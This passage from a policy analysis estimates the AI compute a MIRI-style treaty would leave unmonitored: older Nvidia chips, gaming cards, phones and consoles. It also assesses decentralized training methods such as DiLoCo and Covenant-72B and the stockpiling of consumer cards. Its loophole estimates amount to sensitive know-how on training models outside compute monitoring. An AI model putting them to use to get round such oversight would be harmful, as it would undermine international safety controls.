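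Epoch AI's February 2025 analysis of installed Nvidia chips instead used a dataset of AI clusters to estimate which chips entered service each quarter, then scaled the numbers up to match Nvidia's revenue. The known clusters covered only about 20 percent of spending, so the method assumes that the unknown ones had the same mix of chips. The analysis estimates that Ampere chips, the A100's generation, provided 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s at the end of 2021, equivalent to about 700,000 A100s. This is reasonably close to the estimate from revenue.

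Epoch's two datasets give different figures for A100 sales after 2021. In the February analysis, Ampere computing power peaks at 8.9 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 2024, which implies that Nvidia sold another 2.1 million A100s after 2021. The newer sales table lists only about 1.0 million for 2022 and 2023, including the A800, a version for China. Price assumptions probably explain much of the gap. The February analysis assumed that chip prices fall by 30 percent a year, which raises the number of chips estimated from a given revenue, but press reports still put the A100 at around $10,000 in 2023. The newer figure is more credible, and adding the earlier 700,000 gives 1.7 million A100s in total.

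The February analysis's estimate for the V100 peaks at 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP/s, or 880,000 chips, which is probably too high. At about $10,000 each, those chips would have cost $8.8 billion, nearly three times Nvidia's data-center revenue in the year to January 2020. Revenue the year before was not dramatically higher, although AnandTech's *NVIDIA Releases Q4 FY2020 Earnings* describes much of fiscal 2020 as weaker than the same points of fiscal 2019.

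The same analysis gives about 100,000 P100s, which are too slow to matter. It has no entry for the T4, presumably because T4s went into ordinary cloud servers instead of large AI clusters. A reasonable allowance is 400,000 T4s, or 26,000 H100e, which would be a billion dollars of sales at $2,500 each.

Under a limit on total capacity like MIRI's, Google's older TPUs would add almost no computing power outside the agreement. Google owned essentially all its TPUs until it decided to sell some in 2026, and inspectors would be monitoring its data centers anyway. Epoch thinks the vast majority of Huawei's Ascend chips were less than two years old at the start of 2026, so the first Ascend 910 would add only a small, though unknown, amount.

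### How long the chips last

An owner may retire a chip because it has broken or because a newer one does the same work more cheaply. Only a breakdown reduces the world's computing power. A chip that cloud companies no longer find worth running could still train a model for someone willing to pay for the electricity.

Much of the public argument is about the economic life of AI chips. SpaceDaily reported in late 2025 that critics such as the investor Michael Burry put it at two or three years, while Nvidia defends the industry's estimate of four to six. Epoch AI assumes three to six years in its sales data. Chips drop out of the largest training runs fairly quickly. For designs from the V100 onward, Epoch found that the last top-ten model trained on a chip appeared a median of 3.9 years after the chip's release. Developers of smaller notable models used some chips for up to 6.5 years. Air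 Street Press projects that mentions of the A100 in research papers will hold steady in 2026, while mentions of the V100 will fall by 34 percent.

Physical failure seems to be slower, though the most quoted statistics can mislead. While training a Llama model on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days, or one per chip every nine years. Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 Nvidia chips, averaged one failure per chip every 2.9 years. At a constant rate, only about 36 percent of Titan's chips would have gone three years without a failure. But data cited in Sean Goedecke's blog post *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* (2026) show that over 95 percent of the chips in Titan's best-cooled cages survived that long. Better cooling explains some of the difference, but many of the recorded failures must have been faults that didn't destroy the chip. After six years,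 survival in the best-cooled cages ranged from over 60 percent to over 90 percent, depending on the chip's position.

Titan's successor, Summit, ran more than 27,000 V100s from 2018 to 2024, and Goedecke found no sign that its operators had to buy a second set.

In its February 2025 analysis, Epoch assumed a mean chip life of five years with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, and estimated installed Nvidia computing power at about 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s at the end of 2024. Assuming a mean life of three years lowered the total only to about 3 × 10^21 FLOP/s, mainly because most of the chips were new. The five-year assumption is pessimistic for old chips, since it implies that only 25 percent survive six years, far below the rate in Titan's best-cooled cages. Epoch also tested a mean of nine years, which implies that 98 percent survive six years and is probably too optimistic.

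Resale moves old chips from large owners to small ones. If prices fall by 30 percent a year, a $12,000 A100 costs about $2,000 after five years, which many university labs and some individuals can afford. Second-hand chips are still a small part of the total stock of chips. Epoch reasons that if owners sell after three years and the stock grows 2.3-fold a year, resold chips make up less than a twelfth of it.

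### What survives at the end of 2026

Applying the two mean lives to each year's sales gives the following amounts, in H100e:

| Chip | Number sold | If none had failed | Five-year mean life | Nine-year mean life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and A800 | 1.7 million | 540,000 | 300,000 | 540,000 |
| V100 | 880,000 | 110,000 | 13,000 | 96,000 |
| T4 | 400,000 | 26,000 | 4,000 | 25,000 |
| P100 | 100,000 | 2,000 | almost none | 1,000 |
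| Total | | 680,000 | 320,000 | 660,000 |

A100s make up most of the total under both assumptions. The assumed lifetime changes the number of A100s by less than a factor of two but the number of V100s by a factor of seven, because most V100s are now between six and nine years old. If the higher A100 count from the February analysis were right, the nine-year total would be about a million H100e.

### When an owner could lawfully keep them

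MIRI's draft limits the combined capacity of all the chips in a cluster, so an old chip counts in proportion to its speed. The limit of 16 H100e is equivalent to 50 A100s or 126 V100s. The memory test that MIRI added in April 2026 is stricter for every older chip in the first table. It allows only 16 A100s with 80 GB each, or 40 V100s with 32 GB each.

A per-chip threshold would cover a chip only if that chip alone exceeded a set performance level. American export controls include thresholds of this kind, and the H100 exceeds them almost tenfold, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). Such a rule is easier to apply because an inspector needs only the model name and doesn't have to decide which machines belong to one cluster, but owners could keep any number of exempt chips.

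A hall of 1,000 V100s runs at 125,000 TFLOP/s, or 126 H100e. That is eight times MIRI's limit, so the owner would have to declare the chips. If a treaty instead covered only chips with at least a fifth of an H100's 16-bit speed, V100s would be exempt, and the owner could keep the hall without telling anyone. At 50 percent utilization, the hall would reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's ban begins, in 185 days. A machine with Summit's 27,000 V100s would also be exempt and would reach that level in about a week.

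How much old hardware would stay outside under MIRI's rule depends on how much of it is in small sets, which nobody has measured. Air Street Press tracks only 41,208 A100s, about 2 percent of those sold. Old chips are probably more scattered than new ones because of resale, so 5, 15 and 30 percent are reasonable guesses for the share in small sets. The table combines those guesses with the five-year total, the midpoint and the nine-year total, in H100e:

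| Rule | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate limit of 16 H100e | 16,000 | 74,000 | 200,000 |
| V100s and slower chips exempt, A100s under the aggregate limit | 32,000 | 130,000 | 280,000 |
| All Nvidia chips older than the H100 exempt | 320,000 | 490,000 | 660,000 |

How the agreement treats the A100 matters most. In the middle case, exempting everything older than the H100 would leave nearly seven times as much computing power outside the agreement as an aggregate limit would, not counting Google's TPUs, which an exemption by age would also cover. The first row overlaps slightly with the estimate for small clusters, because Epoch's world total includes the A100s sold in 2022 and 2023.

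### A small share of a fast-growing total

The surviving Nvidia chips make up 0.6 to 1.3 percent of a world stock of about 50 million H100e. Their share of the world's training speed is about half that, since most newer chips can train at 8-bit precision.

The share was much larger until recently. In Epoch's February analysis, chips older than the H100 supplied all of Nvidia's installed computing power at the end of 2021 and 23 percent at the end of 2024. The share fell mainly because chipmakers added so much new capacity, not because old chips failed. The capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. When the total more than doubles every year, chips that are out of production lose over half their share annually even if none break. The 680,000 H100e of older Nvidia chips ever sold would have been about 10 percent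 of the world stock at the end of 2024, 3.4 percent a year later and 1.4 percent at the end of 2026.

Fast growth also means that each generation leaves behind far more old hardware than the one before. If governments sign a treaty in 2029, the H100 will be seven years old. Nvidia had sold about 4 million Hopper chips outside China by late 2025, and these have six times the computing power of all its older chips combined.

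## Consumer graphics cards, computers and phones

Gaming cards are weak AI chips, but manufacturers ship tens of millions of them a year. By comparison, Nvidia sold fewer than three million Hopper chips in 2024. The total computing power of gaming cards is the number still in use multiplied by the H100e of an average card.

### How many graphics cards are in use

Most published figures on graphics card shipments come from one market research firm, Jon Peddie Research. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia dominates gaming GPU market with 95 percent share* gives the firm's count of 44.28 million desktop cards in 2025, up from 34.7 million in 2024. TechSpot's *2022 might have been the worst year for desktop dedicated graphics* puts 2022 at about 38 million. Peddie's *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* reports 12.5 million cards in the second quarter of 2026, which implies about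 11.4 million in the first. Peddie's *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (2026) reports that shipments fell to 11.2 million in the third quarter because AI demand was using up the supply of memory and driving up card prices.

If the fourth quarter is similar, the 2026 total will be about 46 million. Manufacturers shipped roughly 190 million desktop cards in five years, counting an assumed 30 million for 2023.

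It is less clear how many of these cards people still use. The firm forecasts the installed base, but its forecasts keep changing. For 2028, GFreeman, in *JPR*, relayed a figure of 119 million cards. Peddie (2025) later put it at 163 million, and GraphicSpeak's *JPR releases Q4’25 AIB report* gives 172 million. A range of 120 to 190 million for the end of 2026 roughly covers these forecasts and the shipment total.

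Gaming laptops are harder to count. Tom's Hardware's *Discrete graphics card sales hit four-year record despite soaring memory prices* estimates that about 20 million discrete graphics processors (chips separate from the main processor) were sold in the second quarter of 2026. Subtracting the 12.5 million desktop cards leaves 7.5 million for laptops, or 30 million a year at that rate.

Another calculation gives a lower number. I-Connect007's *3Q25 GPU Shipments Up 2.5% as Data Center GPUs Surge 145%* (2025) reports shipments of 65 million PC processors in the third quarter of 2025 and a forecast that a quarter of PCs will have discrete graphics. Applying that share to the shipments gives about 16 million discrete graphics processors. *Global add-in board market* (Peddie, 2025) reports 12.0 million desktop cards in the same quarter, so only about 4 million processors would have gone into laptops.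 Between 60 and 130 million gaming laptops are probably in use.

### How gaming cards compare with an H100

Nvidia made more than 90 percent of the desktop cards sold in 2025, so its specifications are a good guide to the whole stock:

| Card | Launch | Memory (GB) | 16-bit training speed (TFLOP/s) | 8-bit training speed (TFLOP/s) | Advertised "AI TOPS" | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4060 | 2023 | 8 | 30 | 60 | 242 | 0.03 |
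| RTX 5060 | 2025 | 8 | 38 | 77 | 614 | 0.04 |
| RTX 5070 | 2025 | 12 | 62 | 123 | 988 | 0.06 |
| RTX 4090 | 2022 | 24 | 165 | 330 | 1,321 | 0.17 |
| RTX 5090 | 2025 | 32 | 210 | 419 | 3,352 | 0.21 |

The advertised speeds are 8 to 16 times the 16-bit training speeds. The RTX 5090's advertised speed of 3,352 trillion operations per second assumes 4-bit numbers and sparse matrices, in which half the values are zeros in a fixed pattern that the chip can skip. Ordinary training doesn't use sparse matrices, and 4-bit training is still unusual. Without sparsity, the speed is 1,676 trillion with 4-bit numbers and 838 trillion with 8-bit numbers.

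When a chip multiplies matrices, it adds up a long series of products, and developers usually keep the running sum in 32 bits so that rounding errors don't accumulate. Nvidia's data-center chips do this at full speed, but its gaming cards do it at half speed. This further halving leaves 419 TFLOP/s with 8-bit numbers and 210 with 16-bit numbers. Someone willing to keep the sums in 16 bits could get up to twice the speeds in the table, at some risk of spoiling the training run.

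The gaming card advertised at 3,352 is worth about a fifth of an H100, but dividing that figure by the H100's 16-bit speed would make it seem worth 3.4 H100s. Advertised speeds also exaggerate the progress between generations. An RTX 5060 is about 27 percent faster than an RTX 4060 in training, but its advertised speed is 2.5 times as high, mostly because it is a 4-bit speed and the RTX 4060's is an 8-bit speed.

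MIRI's statement that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer hardware is true only of the most expensive cards. An H100 is about 16 times as fast as an RTX 5070 and 26 times as fast as an RTX 5060. On speed alone, MIRI's limit of 16 H100e would allow about 400 RTX 5060s in one building. The stricter memory test would allow 160, which is still enough for a large internet café.

Prices give a rough estimate of the average card's computing power. Peddie valued the third-quarter 2025 market at $8.8 billion, or about $730 per card. At Nvidia's list prices ($299 for an RTX 5060, $549 for an RTX 5070 and $1,999 for an RTX 5090), $1,000 buys 0.11 to 0.13 H100e, so $730 would buy about 0.08. Shops often charged more than the list price, especially for the fastest cards, so 0.06 H100e per card is a better guess for 2025 and 2026 sales.

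Nvidia's revenue also suggests that it sells mostly cheaper models. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's full-year Gaming revenue hit a record $16 billion* gives a total equal to roughly $260 per desktop or laptop graphics processor sold, too little for many of them to have been top models. When gaming revenue rose 49 percent in one quarter of 2025, Nvidia singled out the cheaper RTX 5060 as a key factor, according to TweakTown's *GeForce RTX 5060 is NVIDIA's 'fastest-ramping x60-class GPU ever'*.

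Cards sold between 2022 and 2024 are slower, averaging perhaps 0.035 H100e. Laptop chips have similar designs but less power and cooling, so 0.03 H100e is a reasonable average for them.

### The total

These inputs give the following estimates for the end of 2026:

| Case | Desktop cards in use | H100e per card | Gaming laptops in use | H100e per laptop | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 120 million | 0.035 | 60 million | 0.02 | 5.4 million |
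| Middle | 165 million | 0.05 | 90 million | 0.03 | 11 million |
| High | 190 million | 0.07 | 130 million | 0.04 | 18.5 million |

The middle case equals about 22 percent of the world's 50 million H100e of dedicated AI chips. That share is down from around 40 percent a year earlier, because the stock of AI chips has more than doubled while the stock of gaming cards has grown much more slowly.

Consumer cards almost certainly account for the largest share of the raw computing power left outside the agreement. In the middle cases, small clusters, missing chips and older accelerators add up to about 1.1 million H100e, a tenth of what the gaming cards and laptops have. Even the low case for consumer cards is about as large as the high cases for the other three combined. Under MIRI's draft, owners could legally keep nearly all of this consumer hardware.

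If consumer cards counted at their full speed, they alone would make up 18 percent of the combined total. Yet Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of Plan A, make the common claim that about 99 percent of "AI-relevant" computing power is in large data centers. That figure makes sense only if almost none of the cards' speed is relevant to AI.

All these figures use 16-bit speed. As with the A100, converting them at the H100's 8-bit speed would overstate the performance of Nvidia gaming cards older than the RTX 40 series, which began in late 2022.

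### Consoles, Apple computers and phones

The evidence on other devices is much weaker, and the numbers below are allowances that could each be wrong by a factor of three or more:

| Device | Number in use | 16-bit speed of each (TFLOP/s) | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent game consoles | 100 million | 20 | 2.0 million |
| Apple computers | 100 million | 5 | 0.5 million |
| Other PCs without a separate graphics chip | 2 billion | 2 | 4.0 million |
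| Smartphones | 4.5 billion | 1 | 4.6 million |

These devices add about 11 million H100e to the roughly 11 million in the middle case for graphics cards, bringing the raw total for consumer hardware to 22 million.

Consoles are fast for their price, but their makers lock them so that owners can run only approved software. An organizer would need Sony's or Microsoft's cooperation, or a way around their security.

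In Apple's computers, the main processor and the graphics processor share one pool of memory, so some Macs can hold much larger AI models than a typical gaming card can. Futurum's *How Desktop AI Hubs Could Deflect Over 56.23 TWh* describes the Mac mini as a compact personal AI server for this reason. NVIDIA's RTX Spark computers take the same approach, and NVIDIA says they can run models with 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Both claims are about running finished models, which takes far fewer operations than training them.

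Estimates of phones' total computing power depend heavily on which measure of speed one uses. GSMA Intelligence's *What Does Elon Musk Think About AI on Smartphones?* puts the number of smartphones in use at about 4.5 billion in mid-2025. It gives the speed of a top phone processor as 40 trillion operations per second and that of Nvidia's H200 as 4,000 trillion. If every phone had a top processor, the world's phones would have as much computing power as 45 million H200s, nearly as much as all dedicated AI chips.

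That comparison doesn't apply to training. Most phones are far slower than the best ones, and the advertised speeds of phone processors are usually for 8-bit whole numbers, which suit running a model but not training it. The H200 figure is the speed with sparse matrices, which is twice the ordinary speed. The table instead assumes 1 TFLOP/s per phone for 16-bit arithmetic on the graphics processor, which gives a tenth of the total. Some phones have AI circuits that also handle 16-bit floating-point numbers, so the true figure could be a few times higher.

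### Memory, connections, running time and electricity

Raw speed is a poor measure of what consumer devices could contribute to training, partly because their memory is limited. In a common setup, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, to store the parameter itself, its latest correction and some running averages. An 8 GB card has room for about 500 million parameters, and an H100 for 5 billion. A model with 100 billion parameters needs 1,600 GB, before counting the intermediate results of each calculation. That would take 20 H100s or 200 of the 8 GB cards.

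Consumer cards have plenty of memory in total. Enough RTX 5060s to match one H100's speed have about 200 GB between them, while the H100 has 80 GB. But that memory is split into small pieces, and cards that each hold part of a model have to exchange data constantly. Cards with more memory are spreading slowly. The Verge's *Nvidia* (2026) quotes the company's announcement of a 12 GB version of its RTX 5070 laptop chip, alongside the existing 8 GB version.

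Data moves far more slowly between homes than inside a data center. H100s in the same server can exchange 900 gigabytes per second, while a home connection that uploads at 100 megabits per second sends 0.0125 gigabytes per second, about 72,000 times less. If many machines each trained their own copy of a 10-billion-parameter model and had to send a 16-bit correction for every parameter after each step, each machine would upload 20 gigabytes per step, which would take 27 minutes. Developers can send much less data than this, and experiments in training over the internet have measured how much speed they still lose.

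Most home computers are also off or busy for much of the day. If a gaming PC is on for six hours and its owner plays for three of them, it is free for only three hours, or an eighth of the day. An organizer could ask people to leave their machines on overnight, but that would raise their electricity bills. An RTX 5090 draws up to 575 watts, so running it at full power all year would use about 5,000 kilowatt-hours and cost around $750 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Few bedrooms have cooling for that much continuous heat, and thin laptops slow down when they get hot.

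Gaming cards are also less energy-efficient than data-center chips. An H100 draws 700 watts, while matching its training speed takes about 2,700 watts with RTX 5090s or 3,700 watts with RTX 5060s. At 3,000 watts per H100e, running every card and laptop in the middle case at once would take about 33 gigawatts.

This is close to the figure of up to 30 gigawatts that Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, has given for Fortnite players' machines. Zuhair, in *Fortnite Gamers' PCs Have More Combined Compute Than the Top 500 Supercomputers*, reports the claim and compares it with a deal between AMD and Meta for up to 6 gigawatts of AI computing. Sweeney's figure is what all the players' machines would draw if they ran at once. Spread over the game's 110 to 120 million monthly players, it comes to about 260 watts each, a plausible draw for a console or gaming PC. If each of them played for an hour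 a day, the average draw would be just over 1 gigawatt.

Even if all the machines ran continuously, 30 gigawatts would be a poor measure of how much training they could do. That much power would support about 26 million H100e at the efficiency of the large Blackwell site in Texas, but only about 10 million in gaming PCs. The computing speed of consoles and phones would be even harder to use for training.

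### Gathering cards in one place

Several of these problems would disappear if someone bought gaming cards in bulk and put them in a data center. IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank) studied whether Chinese organizations could do this to get around export controls. The study dates from about 2024, since it discusses the American budget request for fiscal 2025 and refers to GPT-5 as a future model.

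Its researchers simulated stockpiling through 2035 in three scenarios. In the first, buyers import cards legally without provoking stricter controls. The second assumes massive investment and broad access to the market, which they consider implausible and treat as an upper bound. In the third, better enforcement pushes some buying into illicit trade. They concluded that a well-funded effort could build a supercomputer of hundreds of thousands or even millions of consumer cards within ten years, and that better policy and enforcement could cut that number by about two-thirds.

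High-end consumer cards were attractive because they cost less than a tenth as much as data-center chips, and IAPS estimated that they gave three to six times as much theoretical speed per dollar. In training large models, a data-center chip would be about three times as fast as a consumer card in 2025 and five times as fast in 2035. An H100 is also three times as fast as an RTX 4090 that keeps its running sums in 16 bits, and six times as fast as one that keeps them in 32 bits.

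That price advantage may have shrunk. At its original price of $1,600, an RTX 4090 cost about $9,600 per H100e, compared with roughly $31,000 for an H100 at MIRI's 2025 price. In April 2026, TweakTown listed a premium version of the card at about $3,400, or $20,000 per H100e. That is an extreme case, since it was a premium model and Nvidia no longer makes the card, but the memory shortage has raised the price of new cards too.

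IAPS expected the practical obstacles to be manageable with a substantial engineering effort. Nvidia's driver license prohibits the use of many gaming cards in data centers, and the cards' shape suits a desktop case better than a server rack. Chinese workshops were already refitting cards with more memory or a different shape. IAPS thought a stockpile would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly and to train, within five years, a model with as much computing power as it expected GPT-5 to use. Even so, the stockpile would provide at most a fifth of the computing power that IAPS forecast from China's own AI chips.

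A million RTX 4090s would be about 170,000 H100e, more than half the middle estimate for all the world's small clusters. As with a hall of V100s, an aggregate limit like MIRI's would cover a data center of these cards, but exempting consumer cards by type would let its owner run it lawfully. That exemption would be a serious gap, because a million cards is only about 2 percent of one year's desktop sales.

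### Plan A's 5 to 10 percent

According to a July 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on devices still in people's homes and pockets would take about 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world. The blogger thinks it is barely possible that the Chinese government could enlist that many, but not secretly.

Astral Codex Ten does not show its calculation, but the totals above allow a rough check. Consumer devices other than consoles total about 20 million H100e, so 5 to 10 percent of them would be 1 to 2 million. At 16-bit speed and 30 percent utilization, that much hardware in a single data center would perform 2.6 to 5.1 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. If a frontier training run takes 10^27 FLOP, a round number for illustration, the pooled devices could finish it in 100 days at 20 to 40 percent of the data center's efficiency.

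The estimate is therefore reasonable if the losses from home connections, small memory and part-time use are no worse than that. For phones, the losses could easily be much worse. At a pooling efficiency of 5 percent, the same run would need about 40 percent of the world's phones and computers.

The 5 percent figure can also overstate the share of devices needed, because computing power is unevenly spread. Gaming PCs and laptops are under 4 percent of the world's phones and computers but have more than half of the combined speed. An organizer who wanted 1 million H100e could get it from about 23 million gaming machines alone, or roughly one in every 300 phones and computers. That is far below 5 percent, but it is still more than half the number of desktop graphics cards sold worldwide in a year.

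## How much of the dispersed compute one training run could use

In the middle cases for the end of 2026, about 12 million H100e of AI chips and gaming hardware would stay outside the monitored facilities, plus 11 million in phones, consoles and ordinary computers. The amount that one training run could use depends on the formula's two discounts, pooling efficiency and enrollment share. Hours when machines are off or busy lower the enrollment share.

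### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Training a language model takes many small corrections. At each step, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how every parameter should change to predict that text better, and apply the changes. If several machines each hold a copy of the model and process different text, they have to average their changes before the next step to keep the copies identical.

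Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long this would take over home connections, which typically upload about 60 megabits per second. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, sending one set of changes and receiving the average takes about 8 days at 32 bits per parameter. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments) in batches of 63 million, or 235,000 steps, so the exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years. Each exchange could finish within ten minutes only if the model had no more than about 600 million parameters.

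Unreliable machines are another problem. In ordinary training, no step ends until every machine has finished, so one slow or broken machine holds up the rest. *Agora* (2026), which presents a system for training over the internet, notes that even Meta's centralized Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Home computers would drop out far more often.

### How published methods cut the traffic

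The best-known remedy is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps without contacting the others, then sends the difference between the shared model it started from and its updated copy. The sites average these differences and use the average to update the shared model, carrying over some momentum from earlier rounds. According to Epoch AI, DiLoCo's inventors went up to 500 steps between exchanges, which cuts traffic 500-fold, with only a small loss of quality.

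That is still not enough for a very large model on a home connection. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulated training a 671-billion-parameter model on fast clusters in different places. Ordinary training needed links of 324 gigabits per second to spend half its time computing. Synchronizing the sites every 300 steps reduced this to 1.7 gigabits per second, about 28 times a home upload speed. Slower sites would need less bandwidth because each step would take them longer.

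Streaming DiLoCo spreads out the traffic by dividing the parameters into groups and exchanging one group at a time while training continues. Decoupled DiLoCo also removes the need to wait for every site. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready and gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a Google team, reports training a 12-billion-parameter model at eight sites in four regions of the United States. Training ran about as fast as the same method in one data center, while ordinary training across those sites was more than 10 to 20 times slower. Another test mixed two generations of Google's chips. Waiting for the slower chips left 16 percent of the capacity idle, and Decoupled DiLoCo used all of it without making the model worse.

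Sites can also compress what they send. The Google team found that using 4 bits per value instead of 16 raised the model's error by only 0.09 percent, but 2 bits raised it by 32 percent. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) nevertheless used 2 bits successfully in *Covenant-72B*. Each of their sites sends only the largest 1 in 64 changes and keeps a running record of the rest, so that small changes accumulate until they are large enough to send. This shrinks each message 146-fold. Combined with exchanging only every 30 steps, it reduces traffic by a factor of about 4,400, which would cut the 5,000 years in Epoch's example to a little over one year.

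All these methods assume that each site can hold a complete copy of the model. A large model would not fit in a gaming card's memory, so the cards' owners would have to split it, with each machine holding a few layers and passing its results to the next. The traffic between machines then depends on the model's width, which is the number of values each layer passes on per token. Doubling the width doubles the traffic but quadruples the computation, so larger models lose a smaller share of their time to slow links.

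Even so, the traffic is heavy without compression. Covenant-72B passes 8,192 numbers per token from one layer to the next. If each number takes 16 bits, a home connection could send about 460 tokens' worth per second, enough to use only about 6 percent of the capacity of an RTX 5060 holding one layer. Pluralis Research, a startup, has compressed this traffic up to 100-fold and used the method to train a 7.5-billion-parameter model with volunteers. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) cites an earlier experiment that split a 1-billion-parameter model across Nvidia T4s and ran roughly 20 percent slower than centralized training. Those machines had much better connections than a typical home has.

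### What pooling costs

Pooled machines lose time while they wait for each other. They also learn less from each operation, because copies that train separately for a while partly repeat or undo each other's work. Charles and colleagues measured this second cost by training models of many sizes with ordinary methods and with DiLoCo, on the same amount of text. The table gives the increase in the model's prediction error (its loss):

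| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies | Extra compute to make up for 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | +0.5% | +1.5% | +3.1% | 1.9-fold |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% | 1.4-fold |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% | 1.25-fold |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested | |

The last column converts differences in error into compute using the paper's own scaling law. Under that law, error falls very slowly as models grow, so a 1 percent difference in error represents a lot of computation. Epoch AI concludes from the same data that going from one copy to eight is like cutting compute by a factor of 1.5.

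Epoch then extends this to 10,000 copies. If every eightfold increase in copies multiplies the compute needed by another 1.5, the total increase is about 6-fold. But 10,000 is 1,250 times the largest number that Charles and colleagues tested, and 500 times the number of sites in Covenant-72B. The true increase could be smaller, since the penalty for eight copies shrinks as models grow. The Google team's eight-site models roughly matched ordinary training at up to 9 billion parameters, and quality slipped only slightly with 16 sites. But the penalty for four copies stopped shrinking, staying between 0.2 and 0.3 percent at 2.4, 4 and 10 billion parameters.

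The penalty at 10,000 copies could also be much worse than 6-fold. In Covenant-72B, each site processed about 12 million tokens between exchanges. Ten thousand such sites would process 118 billion, so they would get through that model's entire training text with only nine updates to the shared model, which is far too few. The sites could exchange more often, but they would then spend more time waiting.

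There is little evidence for larger models. Clark, in *Import AI 418*, describes a Chinese test of a related method, DiLoCoX, on a 107-billion-parameter model with 20 servers and links limited to 1 gigabit per second. The error was 4.20, against 3.90 for ordinary training. The researchers call the degradation negligible, which seems generous, because the gap of 0.30 is larger than the 0.19 improvement that Charles and colleagues got by going from 550 million to 1.3 billion parameters. However, the DiLoCoX researchers trained the model only partway, and the gap might have narrowed later.

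### Public runs over the internet

Several groups have trained complete models this way. The table compares three of them with two models from ordinary data centers, using the rule of thumb that training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

| Model | Where | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1.0 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
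| Consilience (first run) | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Data center | 7 billion | 2.0 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 41.7% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Data center | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

INTELLECT-1 scored little better than the 25 percent that guessing would get on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Consilience used nearly five times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 and did worse on all seven tests that Lidin and colleagues ran. Covenant-72B was the first of the three to come close to a good centrally trained model of its size. It beat LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU with a little over half the computation, but did worse on most of the other tests.

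This comparison doesn't prove that pooling compute didn't make the model worse. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and developers have learned a lot since then about choosing training text. A centralized run in 2026 with Covenant-72B's budget would probably have produced a better model.

Covenant-72B was the largest decentralized training run when Lidin and colleagues described it in March 2026, and it used about half the 10^24 FLOP at which MIRI's ban would begin. Epoch estimates that the largest decentralized runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. That growth seems to have slowed. INTELLECT-1's technical report appeared 15 months before Covenant-72B's, and computation grew eightfold between the two runs, or about 5-fold a year. At that rate, decentralized runs would not be catching up with frontier models.

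Covenant-72B was trained by about 20 participants, each with at least eight Nvidia B200s (a Blackwell chip), who computed for 20 minutes at a time and then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates. Lidin and colleagues therefore report that the chips spent 94.5 percent of the time computing, up from 82.1 percent for INTELLECT-1. They give the download speed as at most 500 megabits per second, but their compression settings imply updates of about 2 gigabytes per participant, and downloading 19 of those at that speed would take ten minutes. The speeds were probably in megabytes per second, which would make the connections eight times faster. At 500 megabits per second, the participants would have spent about a third of their time waiting.

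A chip can also be busy and still run well below its peak speed. The batch sizes and round times in the paper imply about 7 × 10^16 useful FLOP/s, or about 22 percent of the participating chips' 16-bit peak, compared with perhaps 40 percent in a well-run data center. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, but the organizers applied only 16.9 of the updates to the shared model, partly because they capped the number at 20 and partly because some submissions failed quality checks.

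Together, these losses leave about 39 percent of what a data center would get from the same chips. If separate copies also waste compute at the rate Epoch assumes (about 1.8-fold for 20 copies), pooling efficiency was roughly 0.2. An organizer who trusted all the sites would not have to discard updates, which would raise the figure to about 0.3.

### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

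Those runs were all pretraining, the long initial phase on general text. Developers then often use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. The model writes many attempted solutions to each problem, a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Most of the machines only write attempts. A 10,000-token attempt is about 40 kilobytes of text, over a million times smaller than a full set of changes to a 32-billion-parameter model. The machines also need updated copies of the parameters, but they can use a version that is two to five training steps old and download the next one in the background.

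Prime Intellect, the startup behind INTELLECT-1, trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, in this way with more than 800 machines. Epoch AI reports that writing attempts took four times as much computing power as updating the model, so about 80 percent of the work could tolerate slow links. However, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seems to do worse than the model it started from, though they are unsure whether decentralization was the reason.

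Reinforcement learning also has to start from a capable pretrained model. How fast a chip generates attempts depends more on the speed of its memory than on the speed of its arithmetic, so it performs fewer FLOP per hour than in pretraining. This loss occurs in data centers too, so it should be counted in utilization.

### Who would take part

The best evidence on enrollment comes from projects that pooled computers for other purposes. Epoch AI uses three comparisons, which measure quite different things.

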